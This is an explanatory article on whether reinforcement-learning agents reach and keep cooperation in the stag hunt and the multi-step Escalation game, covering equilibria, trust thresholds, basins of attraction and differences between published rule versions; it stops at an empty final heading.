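# Escalation games in multi-agent reinforcement learning: whether learning agents reach and keep cooperation

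## Background: games with several equilibria and agents that learn them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Researchers often study very small games because they can work out in advance what good behaviour would be and then check whether the agents learn it.

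The Escalation game has several equilibria. Two agents earn a point for every step they take together, and an agent whose partner walks away loses more the longer the pair has kept going. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used it to test whether agents learn to cooperate when cooperating is risky. For any such game, we can ask whether training leads the agents to reach cooperation and whether they hold it through further training, noise, or a change of partner or reward. These questions are easy to confuse. Answering either one takes some game theory and a little machine learning, and most of the necessary background fits in a two-by-two table.

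### The stag hunt

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. For two players with rewards R₁ and R₂, the strategies s₁ and s₂ form a Nash equilibrium if

R₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ R₁(s, s₂) for every alternative s open to player 1,

and the matching inequality holds for player 2. The important word is "alone". The definition excludes any improvement that one player could make single-handed, but not improvements that both could make by moving together. So a game can have a good equilibrium and a bad one, and players at the bad one have no individual reason to leave.

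The usual example is the stag hunt. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces it to a passage in Rousseau, where a party is hunting deer, a hare runs past one of the hunters, and he abandons his post to chase it. In the game version, two hunters each choose stag or hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching the stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, illustrate it with these payoffs (agent 1's comes first in each cell):

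| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | −10, 3 |
| Agent 1 hunts hare | 3, −10 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are a = 4 when both players hunt stag, b = 3 for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, c = −10 for hunting stag while the partner hunts hare, and d = 1 when both hunt hare. Any game with a > b ≥ d > c is a stag hunt.

If both agents hunt stag, one that switches alone drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, one that switches alone drops from 1 to −10. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. Joint stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it pays every player more than any other equilibrium does. It is also Pareto optimal, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains as meaning that no agent's reward can be raised without lowering another's. Joint hare is not Pareto optimal, because switching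 together to stag would raise both agents' rewards from 1 to 4.

### How much trust cooperation takes

So why would anyone hunt hare? Because of the −10. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag is then worth pa + (1 − p)c on average, and hunting hare is worth pb + (1 − p)d. Stag is the better choice when

p(a − b) > (1 − p)(d − c).

On the left is the gain from joining a partner who cooperates, and on the right the loss from trusting one who doesn't, each weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives the belief threshold, the lowest probability of the partner cooperating at which cooperating is worthwhile:

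p* = (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

For the payoffs in the table, this threshold is 11/(1 + 11) = 11/12, or about 92%. An agent that is 90% sure its partner will hunt stag should still hunt hare, because its expected payoff is 2.6 from stag and 2.8 from hare.

Most of that comes from c, the payoff for hunting stag alone, which neither agent receives in either equilibrium (both hunt stag or both hunt hare). With the other payoffs fixed, the threshold falls to 1/2 at c = 0 and rises to 101/102 at c = −100. The lower c is, the more confident an agent must be that its partner will hunt stag before it will do so itself.

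John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who published a general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988, called the safer kind of equilibrium risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, it is the equilibrium whose action is best when the partner is equally likely to do either. At even odds the table gives −3 for stag and 2 for hare, so joint hare is risk-dominant. An equivalent test is whether p* is above 1/2. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer has this inequality backwards: stag is risk-dominant when p* is *below* 1/2.)

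Payoff dominance and risk dominance can favor the same equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a game that pays both agents 3 if they agree on one action, 1 if they agree on the other, and nothing if they disagree. The threshold is 1/4, so the better equilibrium is also the safer one. The two criteria can also conflict without a payoff as low as −10. In Skyrms's version of the stag hunt, a hare is always worth 3, a shared stag 4 and a failed stag hunt 0. These payoffs put the threshold at 3/4, and Skyrms concludes that rational players can still coordinate on the stag but need "a measure of trust" to do it.

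The threshold also affects which equilibrium learning agents reach. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe simple learners that start with a belief about how likely the partner is to hunt stag, choose the best action given that belief, and then move the belief towards what the partner actually did. If both start above p*, both hunt stag, and each becomes more confident that the other will keep doing so. If both start below p*, neither hunts stag, and each comes to think the other is less likely to. If they start on opposite sides, the outcome depends on how quickly each one updates. If the starting beliefs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then with the payoffs in the table, both agents start above 11/12 in only 1 case out of 144, both start below it in 121,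 and they start on opposite sides in the other 22.

### Why the stag hunt is not a prisoner's dilemma

If the lone hare hunter's payoff rises from 3 to 5, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Hunting hare then yields more against both a stag hunter (5 rather than 4) and a hare hunter (1 rather than −10), so an agent should hunt hare whatever it believes about its partner. Joint hare is the only equilibrium, even though both agents would prefer the 4 each they would get from joint stag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the ordering as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for joint cooperation, P the punishment for joint defection, and S the payoff of a lone cooperator. In a stag hunt R is larger than T, so joint cooperation is also an equilibrium.

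Two agents cooperating in a stag hunt each have a reason to continue as long as the other does, whereas in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma each has a reason to stop. The stag hunters agree about which equilibrium is best but lack assurance that their partner will cooperate, which is why some game theorists call the stag hunt the "assurance" game. Letting the players move one after the other is enough to secure cooperation in the stag hunt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. A hunter who has seen the other go for the stag should follow, so the first mover can safely go for the stag.

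Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. He then adds a 60% chance of another round after every round. Players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. Two trigger players expect 7.5 each, and two unconditional defectors expect 5 each. When the two strategies meet, the defector expects 7 and the trigger player 4. These payoffs form a stag hunt in which trigger is the better choice if the partner's chance of playing it is above 2/3. Repetition can therefore create a cooperative equilibrium where there was none, but the players still have to trust each other enough to reach it. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that repeating a stag hunt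 doesn't add a better equilibrium, because the best outcome is already an equilibrium.

### Agents that learn

A Markov game is played in steps. At each step the game is in some state (the agents' positions on a grid, for instance), every agent picks an action, and the actions together determine each agent's reward and the next state. A strategy is now a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can observe. Agents try to maximise their expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. As before, policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected total by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The stag hunt table is a Markov game with a single state and a single step, while the Escalation game has many steps.

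Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises expected reward. The agents play, the algorithm estimates how a small change in each parameter would have affected an agent's reward and updates the parameters accordingly, and then the agents play again. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a common version that discourages large changes in any one update.

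In the stag hunt each agent needs just one parameter, its probability θ of hunting stag, so the whole process fits on a few lines. The gradient of agent 1's expected payoff with respect to θ₁ is

θ₂(a − b) − (1 − θ₂)(d − c) = 12θ₂ − 11.

Agent 1 moves towards stag only if agent 2 currently hunts stag more than 11/12 of the time, which is the same as the belief threshold. The pull towards stag is at most 1, while the pull towards hare can be as large as 11.

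Start both agents at θ = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.01. Each has a gradient of −5, so each drops to 0.45. Now each faces a less reliable partner, the gradient becomes −5.6, and both drop to 0.394. By the seventh update neither ever hunts stag. One optimist doesn't help much either. If agent 1 starts at 0.95 and agent 2 at 0.5, the first update takes agent 1 down to 0.90, already below the threshold, while agent 2 creeps up to 0.504 and then turns back. (These figures use exact gradients. Real agents estimate them from play, which adds noise.)

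Both runs are examples of independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. The term's meaning varies slightly in practice, but *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) sets out a typical protocol, in which each player sees only its own actions, observations and rewards, updates its policy by itself, and shares nothing. Independent learning lets researchers reuse methods designed for a single agent, but it assumes that the other agents behave like a fixed environment. As Garrido-Merchán stresses, this is true only if they are not learning, so the assumption is false during training. In the run from 0.5, every retreat by one agent gave the other a reason to retreat further.

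None of this prevents convergence. Peysakhovich and Lerer observe that if independent learners settle on deterministic strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But that equilibrium may be a poor one. At joint hare, neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy, so gradient updates don't move either agent away, even though each would earn 3 more points at joint stag. As Garrido-Merchán summarizes, convergence in a game with many equilibria doesn't show that the agents perform well. Tang and colleagues focus on which equilibrium agents reach, and show that policy gradient is unlikely to find the stag equilibrium when the risk is high.

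The same thing happens in games with more than one step. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small gridworld where two agents get the highest reward by meeting at one location, but receive a penalty of 10 if the partner strays to a neighbouring square. Meeting at a second location gives a smaller reward, but mistakes there are penalised less. In the paper's experiment, agents that maximised their average reward tended to end up at the second location.

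### Noise and the long run

In the examples so far, the starting point decides the outcome. It matters less when noise is persistent, because a run of accidents can move the agents from one basin to the other. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied a population in which more successful strategies spread, but members occasionally switch at random. The population plays a symmetric two-action game with two strict equilibria, in which anyone who deviates alone does strictly worse. In the long run, a large population with rare random switches settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium.

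The population leaves joint stag much more often than it returns because leaving takes fewer simultaneous accidents. Among 120 hunters who all play the table's game against one another, if everyone hunts stag, roughly ten have to stray to hare at the same time to make hare the better choice for the rest. If everyone hunts hare, roughly 110 have to try stag at the same time to make stag the better choice, which is vastly rarer. Noise hurts cooperation in this game because hunting stag risks a greater loss than hunting hare, but noise isn't always harmful. Mailath and colleagues also found that when the two actions have the same worst-case payoff, the population settles on the better equilibrium.

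Garrido-Merchán exactly solves a milder two-player stag hunt, in which a shared stag pays 4, a hare always pays 3 and a lone stag hunter gets 1. The agents take turns revising their choices. They usually pick the action that pays more, but noise sometimes makes them pick the other one. With a lot of noise, both hunt stag 26% of the time and both hunt hare 43% of the time. With less noise the figures are 11.5% and 85%, and with very little noise both hunt hare 99.995% of the time.

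These results concern keeping cooperation as well as reaching it, since a noisy population that reaches joint stag will eventually lose it. It is less clear how well they apply to a neural network in training. They require noise that never stops, and losing cooperation can take a very long time when accidents are rare. A policy-gradient run lasts for a fixed number of episodes, and its agents often become nearly deterministic well before the end, so the basin they started in may matter more than any long-run average. Garrido-Merchán argues that more samples, larger networks and longer training would not change which equilibrium noisy learners select. That follows for the revision rule in the worked example, but for deep reinforcement learning the argument is closer to an analogy than a proof.

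## The rules of the Escalation game and its many equilibria

The Escalation game spreads the stag hunt over many steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer set the original version on a 5×5 grid. At every step each agent moves one square up, down, left or right, and the two can stand on the same square. One square is lit. Each time both agents step onto the lit square together, each earns 1 point and an adjacent square lights up. The streak length L is the number of consecutive steps they have taken together. At each step an agent can follow, by moving to the lit square, or leave, by stepping off the path. If only one agent follows, the game ends and that agent loses kL points, where k is the penalty multiplier, while the other loses nothing.

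In the most used version, k = 0.9. If the agents have just completed five steps together, each has 5 points. Each finishes the next step with 6 if both follow again, or 5 if both leave. If only one follows, it loses 4.5 points and finishes with 0.5, while the deserter keeps its 5. After 20 joint steps, a lone follower would lose 18 points, but one more joint step would still earn each agent only 1.

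Before the first joint step, L is 0, so an agent that walks onto the first lit square alone loses no points. An agent can lose points only after it has cooperated.

### Escalation Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer also built a version that agents have to learn from the screen. Escalation Pong adapts the Atari game Pong, in which two players each move a paddle to return a ball. Every hit earns both players 1 point. If a player lets the ball pass, the game ends and the *other* player loses an amount proportional to the number of hits so far. In ordinary Pong, the other player would score a point instead. The game can also end at random at any moment.

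The agents receive only the screen image, shrunk to 42×42 pixels, and the change since the previous frame. Neither would otherwise show how long a rally has lasted, so Peysakhovich and Lerer added a patch in the middle of the screen that brightens in proportion to the number of hits. An agent can tell the current stakes from its brightness.

In the stag hunt table, hunting stag is a single labelled action. Peysakhovich and Lerer note in the two-page version of their paper published in 2018 that in these larger games, the safe and risky strategies are both whole policies that map the state of the game to an action. A Pong agent, for example, has to learn how to return the ball before it can learn whether it should.

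### Four papers, several rule books

Later papers reuse the grid game under the same name but with different rules. Tang and colleagues fix k at 0.9. Their main text says that the light reappears on a random square after an agent follows alone, which implies that the game continues. Their appendix says that the game ends when an agent follows alone, but that if both agents leave together, neither is penalized and the game continues. The README for their released code gives the same rule as the appendix, so their agents more likely played by that rule, although the README is also only a description of the game.

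*Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the most explicit rules. A streak begins when both agents and the light are on the same square for the first time, with L at 0. At each step of the streak, both agents earn 1 point, L rises by 1, the light moves to a random adjacent square, and the agents move again. The game ends when the streak does, whether one agent left or both. *Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu, Guo and Fang, 2022) instead makes the light reappear and raises k to 1.5.

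| Version | k | After one agent follows alone | After both leave together | L observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | Varied | Game ends | Not specified | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues, main text | 0.9 | Light reappears at random | Not specified | No |
| Tang and colleagues, appendix | 0.9 | Game ends | No loss, game continues | No, but the network has a memory |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.9 | Game ends | Game ends | Yes |
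| Liu and colleagues | 1.5 | Light reappears at random | Not specified | Not specified |

The first row has a gap because the original rule doesn't clearly cover both agents leaving at once. The rule penalizes "the other agent" when one agent breaks the streak, so read literally, it would penalize both if they left together. Peysakhovich and Lerer probably didn't intend this, because they describe equilibria in which both agents keep a streak to a certain length "but no more", and these make most sense if stopping together carries no penalty.

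The last column matters because an agent can't stop after ten steps unless it can tell the tenth step from the third. A policy that has no memory and sees only positions could always follow, never follow, follow at random, or choose based on the squares, but it couldn't count steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer include L in what the agent observes, as do Zhou and colleagues. Tang and colleagues' agents see only their own position, their partner's and the light's, but their networks contain a gated recurrent unit, which carries information from one step to the next, so an agent can work out L for itself.

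Zhou and colleagues also give the agents a fifth action, standing still, which fixes an oddity of the four-move game. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every move takes an agent from one colour to the other. Two agents that start on different colours are therefore always on different colours, and can't meet on the light, unless one of them loses a move, for instance by walking into the edge of the grid. The fifth action lets an agent wait for one step instead.

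Raising k from 0.9 to 1.5 turns a deserted agent's net gain into a net loss. The agent earns L points during the streak and then loses kL. At k = 0.9 it keeps a tenth of what it earned, so an agent that always follows can't finish below zero, whatever its partner does. At k = 1.5 it ends up 0.5L points behind and would have done better never to start. Following is still risky at k = 0.9, because the points already earned don't depend on the next move. An agent at L = 10 that follows again could gain 1 point or lose 9.

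### Why it matters whether a broken streak ends the game

In the three papers that give an episode length, episodes last at most 50 steps. If a break ends the game, the agents get only one streak, so if they stop after 5 steps, each earns 5 points for the whole episode. If the light reappears after a break, they can start a new streak.

Two random squares on a 5×5 grid are about 3.3 steps apart, so a pair might need four steps without reward to regroup after each streak. If the agents also always stop together, so that neither incurs the penalty, each earns about 28 points in 50 steps from streaks of 5, about 36 from streaks of 10, and 50 from an unbroken streak. Short streaks lose little except the time spent regrouping, and the penalty that either agent risks stays small because L keeps returning to 0.

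This makes results hard to compare across versions. Tang and colleagues, for example, report the total number of cooperation steps per episode. If a break ends the game, a total of 28 means one long streak, and near its end each agent stood to lose about 25 points if its partner deserted. If the light reappears after a break, the same total could come from five or six short streaks in which neither agent risked more than 4.5 points. The first pair has learned to cooperate when desertion would lose the deserted agent many points, while the second may have learned to avoid risking that many.

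### Follow or leave

The equilibria are easier to see without the grid. Assume that the agents have found the light and can always reach the next square, so that the only decision left is whether to follow or leave. Assume also that the game ends when the streak does, as in Zhou and colleagues' version. At streak length L, the next step then has these payoffs (agent 1's first):

| | Agent 2 follows | Agent 2 leaves |
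|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 follows | 1, 1, and the streak continues | −kL, 0 |
| Agent 1 leaves | 0, −kL | 0, 0 |

For any L of at least 1, each step is a stag hunt, with a = 1, b = d = 0 and c = −kL. It is an unusually pure one, because b equals d: an agent that leaves gets 0 whether its partner follows or not, so it gains nothing by letting its partner down. The only reason to leave is the fear that the partner will. (In other games of this kind, such as the centipede game, leaving first pays, which changes the analysis.)

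Now consider whole strategies. Let "stop at N" mean following for N steps and leaving on the next one. Tang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both state, without a proof, that the game has an equilibrium of this kind for every streak length. The proof is short. Suppose agent 2 stops at N, where N is at least 1. Whatever agent 1 does, it ends up leaving after some number of steps n, and there are three cases:

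- If n is less than N, agent 1 earns n points. It loses nothing, but it forfeits the N − n points that it could still have earned.
- If n equals N, the agents leave together and agent 1 earns N.
- If n is greater than N, agent 1 earns N and then follows alone, which costs kN. It finishes with N − kN.

The middle case is the best for any positive k. Randomising between values of n only averages these payoffs, so it can't do better. The same argument holds for agent 2, so two agents that both stop at N are in a Nash equilibrium, and each would do strictly worse by changing alone.

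Never starting (N = 0) is also an equilibrium, but only because of a tie. If agent 2 never follows, agent 1 gets 0 whether it stays away or follows alone, since kL is 0, so neither agent can gain by changing alone. In the reduced game, an agent that never starts gives up a risk-free chance to earn points.

With 50 steps available, there are 50 strict equilibria, plus the tie at zero. Both agents rank them in the same order, and the payoff-dominant one is to follow to the end. This remains an equilibrium even when the agents know when the game will end, because on the last step an agent whose partner follows earns 1 point by following and nothing by leaving. Two agents that have learned to follow to the end have no incentive to stop as long as each expects the other to continue. But two agents that have learned to follow once and stop also have no incentive to change, as long as each expects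 the other to stop then.

The number of joint steps is enough to tell the members of this family apart. Zhou and colleagues used this number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, when they tried an evolutionary algorithm that sorts policies by a short description of their behaviour. They noted that in Escalation each band of values corresponds to one kind of policy.

The full game has other equilibria. Two agents could follow the light until it first reaches an edge of the grid and then leave together, and the same proof would apply as long as they had taken at least one joint step. In other equilibria, the agents randomise. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave these out of their analysis of stag hunts because an agent randomises only if its options are exactly equal in value, and learning quickly breaks that equality.

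### Any two stopping points form a stag hunt

Compare a plan to stop at N with a plan to stop at some later point M. If both agents choose M, each earns M. If both choose N, each earns N. If they choose differently, the agent with the shorter plan earns N and the one with the longer plan earns N − kN. These payoffs satisfy the stag hunt condition for every N of at least 1, with the longer plan in the role of the stag. An agent should choose the longer plan if the probability that its partner has also chosen it is above

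p* = kN / ((M − N) + kN).

The numerator of the fraction is the loss from going on alone, and the denominator is that loss plus the gain from going on together. With k = 0.9, the threshold for a choice between stopping at 5 and stopping at 10 is 4.5/9.5, or about 0.47. For a choice between 5 and 6, it is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. The loss is the same in both cases because the agent's partner stops at L = 5, whether the agent had planned to take one more step or five. The thresholds differ only because the possible gain is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

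A much longer plan can therefore be the safer choice. Stopping at M is risk-dominant over stopping earlier, at N, whenever M is more than (1 + k)N. At k = 0.9, stopping at 10 is risk-dominant over stopping at 5, and stopping at 20 over stopping at 10, but stopping at 6 is not risk-dominant over stopping at 5. If the partner is equally likely to follow either plan, a large extension is easier to justify than a small one. With k still at 0.9 and N above 26, M would have to exceed the episode's 50 steps, so no extension is risk-dominant.

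Escalation Pong doesn't fit this pattern exactly, because its players take turns. Suppose both expect one of them to end a rally after N hits by letting the ball pass. The player who made the last hit earns 1 point for it but then receives the penalty. If the penalty for N hits is more than 1 point, that player would have done better to let the ball pass instead of making that hit. The opponent can reason the same way about the hit before that, so a planned stop after a long rally isn't an equilibrium. Returning every ball until the game ends at random is still an equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer treat both games as having a large set of joint policies that can be ordered by how long the agents coordinate. Pong does have such a set, but fewer of its policies are equilibria than in the other game.

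### How much confidence each step takes

Suppose the agents have reached streak length L, and one of them thinks its partner will follow at the next step with probability p. The threshold p must exceed for the agent to do better by following depends on how far ahead it looks. None of the four papers works out these thresholds, so the figures below are calculations from the rules, for k = 0.9 and a game that ends when the streak breaks.

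An agent that looks only one step ahead compares a gain of 1 with a loss of kL. It should follow if p is greater than (1 − p)kL, which gives

p* = kL / (1 + kL).

An agent that looks ahead to step 50, and is sure that a partner who follows now will also follow at every later step, compares the same loss with a gain of 50 − L points. Its threshold is

p* = kL / (50 − L + kL).

Both are special cases of the formula for two stopping points. The short-sighted agent compares stopping now with stopping one step later, and the far-sighted agent compares stopping now with continuing to the end.

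| Streak length L | Loss if deserted | p*, looking one step ahead | p*, looking ahead to step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 36 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 49 | 44.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At even odds, the short-sighted agent does better by following only at L = 1. By the tenth step, it has to be 90% sure of its partner, while the far-sighted agent has to be only 18% sure. At even odds, the far-sighted agent does better by following until L = 26. The two thresholds meet at L = 49, when only one step is left and the far-sighted agent has no later steps to consider.

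These numbers slightly overstate the advantage of being far-sighted. The agents spend the first few steps of an episode walking to the light, which leaves fewer than 50 for the streak. They also value later rewards slightly less. Peysakhovich and Lerer, Tang and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all use a discount rate of 0.99, so each point is worth 1% less for every step of delay. This discount raises the threshold at L = 10 from 0.18 to 0.21, still far below 0.90.

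A light that reappears makes a much bigger difference. Agents that stop then lose only the time it takes to regroup, because they can earn points again afterwards. If regrouping takes four steps and the agents would then follow the light for the rest of the episode, the gain from continuing at L = 10 is 4 points instead of 40, and the threshold becomes 9/13, or about 0.69. Looking ahead therefore gives agents less reason to keep a long streak going in versions where they can start again after breaking it.

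The low thresholds also depend on the assumption that one more joint step settles all doubt about the partner. Suppose the partner follows with the same probability q at every step, perhaps because it sometimes moves at random. The expected gain from one more step is then q − (1 − q)kL, which falls as L grows. Once it becomes negative it stays negative, so looking further ahead doesn't change the decision, and the agent should stop as soon as the one-step threshold rises above q. That happens at L = 5 with a partner that follows 80% of the time, and at L = 22 with one that follows 95% of the time. Following to the last step is worthwhile only if the partner follows at least about 98% of the time.

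## Why learning agents stop early or never start

An agent that knows how likely its partner is to follow can compare that probability with a threshold, but learning agents begin without this knowledge. At first they move more or less at random, and each learns from a partner doing the same. In the two-by-two stag hunt, we can work out exactly which starting points lead to cooperation.

### Which starting points lead to joint stag

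We can write the policy gradients from the background section in terms of the belief threshold p*. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the agents' probabilities of hunting stag, and D stands for (a − b) + (d − c), the gradients are

agent 1: D(θ₂ − p*)

agent 2: D(θ₁ − p*)

As with the belief-based learners described earlier, the outcome is clear if both agents start on the same side of the threshold p*. If they start on opposite sides, the one above p* falls and the one below it rises, and the outcome depends on which crosses p* first.

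The agents end at joint stag if θ₁ + θ₂ starts above 2p* and at joint hare if it starts below. Adding the gradients shows that this sum changes at the rate D(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2p*), so it moves further from 2p*. Subtracting them shows that θ₁ − θ₂ shrinks, so the agents become more alike as they learn.

With the payoffs in the background table, 2p* is 22/12, or about 1.83. If the agents start with probabilities of hunting stag of 0.98 and 0.87, the sum is 1.85, which is slightly higher. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first agent's probability falls for eight updates while the second's rises. By then both are above 11/12, and both agents go on to hunt stag every time.

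### Three formulas for one probability

Tang and colleagues define ε by a − b = ε(d − c), so ε is the gain from joining a cooperative partner divided by the loss from trusting an uncooperative one. The threshold is then p* = 1/(1 + ε). In the background table, the gain is 1 and the loss is 11, so ε = 1/11. How often does policy gradient reach joint stag if each agent's starting probability of playing stag is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1?

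Tang and colleagues prove that for ε below 1 the probability of success is at most (2ε + ε²)/(1 + ε)², the chance that at least one agent starts above the threshold p*. The bound holds because two agents that both start below p* can't recover. It is loose because it includes every start with only one agent above p*, and most of those fail.

Liu and Fang (2023), in *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, give the probability of success as exactly ε²/(1 + ε)², which is the chance that both agents start above p*. All of those starts succeed, but so do some where only one agent starts above p*, such as 0.98 and 0.87. For agents that follow the exact gradients, the formula is therefore only a lower bound.

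The exact value follows from the condition θ₁ + θ₂ > 2p*. For ε up to 1, the starting points that satisfy it form a right-angled triangle in one corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 2(1 − p*). Its area is 2ε²/(1 + ε)², twice Liu and Fang's figure. (Neither paper gives this formula. It is a calculation from the gradients above. For ε above 1, the area is 1 − 2p*² instead.)

With a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1, the three formulas give:

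| c | p* | At least one agent starts above p* (upper bound) | Both start above p* (lower bound) | θ₁ + θ₂ > 2p* (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 26.5% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| −10 | 0.917 | 16.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

At c = −10, only one mixed start in 22 leads to joint stag.

The upper bound understates how quickly the chance of success falls as the risk grows. When ε is small, halving it roughly halves the bound but divides the exact probability by four. Tang and colleagues conclude that policy gradient needs a number of restarts at least proportional to 1/ε, but by the exact formula the number grows as 1/ε². At c = −10, the bound on the chance of success is about 1 in 6, while the exact probability is 1 in 72.

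If the agents share one policy, the chance of success changes again, because both start at the same θ and no start is mixed. It becomes the chance that θ is above p*, which is 1 in 12 (8.3%) at c = −10.

### Ordinary policy gradient in the matrix game

Tang and colleagues also trained agents with PPO on this game, with c set to −5, −20, −50 and −100 and ten random seeds. The agents rarely reached joint stag, and they reached it less often as c fell. All three formulas predict this decline, but the results don't show which fits best, because even at c = −5 the exact formula predicts only 0.4 successes in ten runs.

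Playing more rounds didn't help. In a version with ten rounds per episode and c = −50, each agent could see what both had done in the previous round. In every run, the two agents together scored 20.00 out of a possible 80, which is the score for hunting hare in every round.

Real training runs may reach joint stag even less often than the formulas suggest, because few of them start from probabilities drawn uniformly at random. A neural network with small initial weights gives every action about the same probability, so both agents start near 0.5. If they start at exactly 0.5, gradient updates lead to joint hare whenever it is risk-dominant. A run can then reach joint stag only if noise in the early updates moves the agents far toward stag.

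Giannou and colleagues proved in 2022 that policy gradient converges to a stable equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that this doesn't determine which equilibrium a run will reach. They started a stag hunt from each point on a 21×21 grid of initial policies, and ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0% of them. The figure rose to 42.6% when each agent's update also accounted for how its behaviour would affect its partner's later learning. If the grid covers the probabilities of hunting stag evenly, a basin of 27% corresponds to a threshold of about 0.63, so this game is much less risky than the one in the background table.

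The basin also depends on the learning rule. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) tests a game that pays 5 for a shared stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, 3 for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and 2 when both hunt hare. The threshold in this game is only 1/2, although the paper calls it high risk. From uniformly random starts, the gradient dynamics above would reach joint stag half the time. Three of the paper's methods reached it in all 30 runs, and the others did not reach it consistently.

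*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses agents that learn the values of actions instead of adjusting a policy directly. The agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the cooperative equilibrium is a trigger strategy. Over a certain range of discount factors, between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting points lead to that equilibrium. With the same payoffs, agents that update their values gradually can reach it from a strictly larger set of starting points than agents that replace their values outright.

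Some learners cooperate even when there is a safe alternative. In a multi-step stag hunt, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports team returns near 60 for the least risk-averse agents, which settled on stag, and near 20 for the most risk-averse, which settled on hare. Two comparison methods also moved towards stag. The claim that policy gradient almost never finds the better equilibrium therefore holds for games with a high threshold, not for stag hunts in general.

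### The first steps of a streak

Escalation begins with a threshold of zero and becomes riskier as the streak grows. Suppose two untrained agents happen to meet on the light under the rules of Zhou and colleagues, with five actions and k = 0.9. Each earns 1 point, and L is now 1. Each agent then picks an action at random, so it follows the light with probability 1/5.

The agents both follow 4% of the time, and each then earns another point. A given agent follows alone 16% of the time and loses 0.9, so it loses by following four times as often as it gains. On average, following at L = 1 is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.52, while leaving is worth 0. The first updates make each agent less likely to follow, which gives its partner more reason to leave.

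We can also calculate how reliable the agents would have to be for learning to go the other way. Suppose that, after meeting, agent 1 follows with probability q₁ at every step and agent 2 with probability q₂. Ignoring the 50-step limit and discounting, agent 1 can expect to earn

q₁q₂/(1 − q₁q₂) − kq₁(1 − q₂)/(1 − q₁q₂)²

from the rest of the streak. The first term is the points from further joint steps, and the second is the expected loss from being left alone. Differentiating with respect to q₁, and then setting both probabilities to q, shows that agent 1 gains by following more often only if

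q(1 + q) > k(1 + q²).

q has to be above 0.83 at k = 0.9 and above 0.41 at k = 0.5. Untrained agents, with q = 0.2, meet the condition only if k is below about 0.23. At higher penalties, agents with this simple kind of policy learn to leave as soon as they have met.

This explains why agents would stop early, but not why they would never start. The first joint step carries no risk, so an agent should still go to the light. Agents may never start because the same network chooses their moves before and after the first meeting. If it learns to step off the light at L = 1, it may also become less likely to approach the light at L = 0. No published experiment on the game tests this directly.

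Agents that can observe L have more options than always following or always leaving. With a partner that follows 90% of the time, an agent should stop at L = 18 for k = 0.5, at L = 10 for k = 0.9 and at L = 6 for k = 1.5. A larger penalty makes it better to stop earlier, but does not rule out cooperation.

An early stop can then outlast the randomness that caused it, because two agents that reliably leave at the same length are in equilibrium.

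### What ordinary learners did in Escalation

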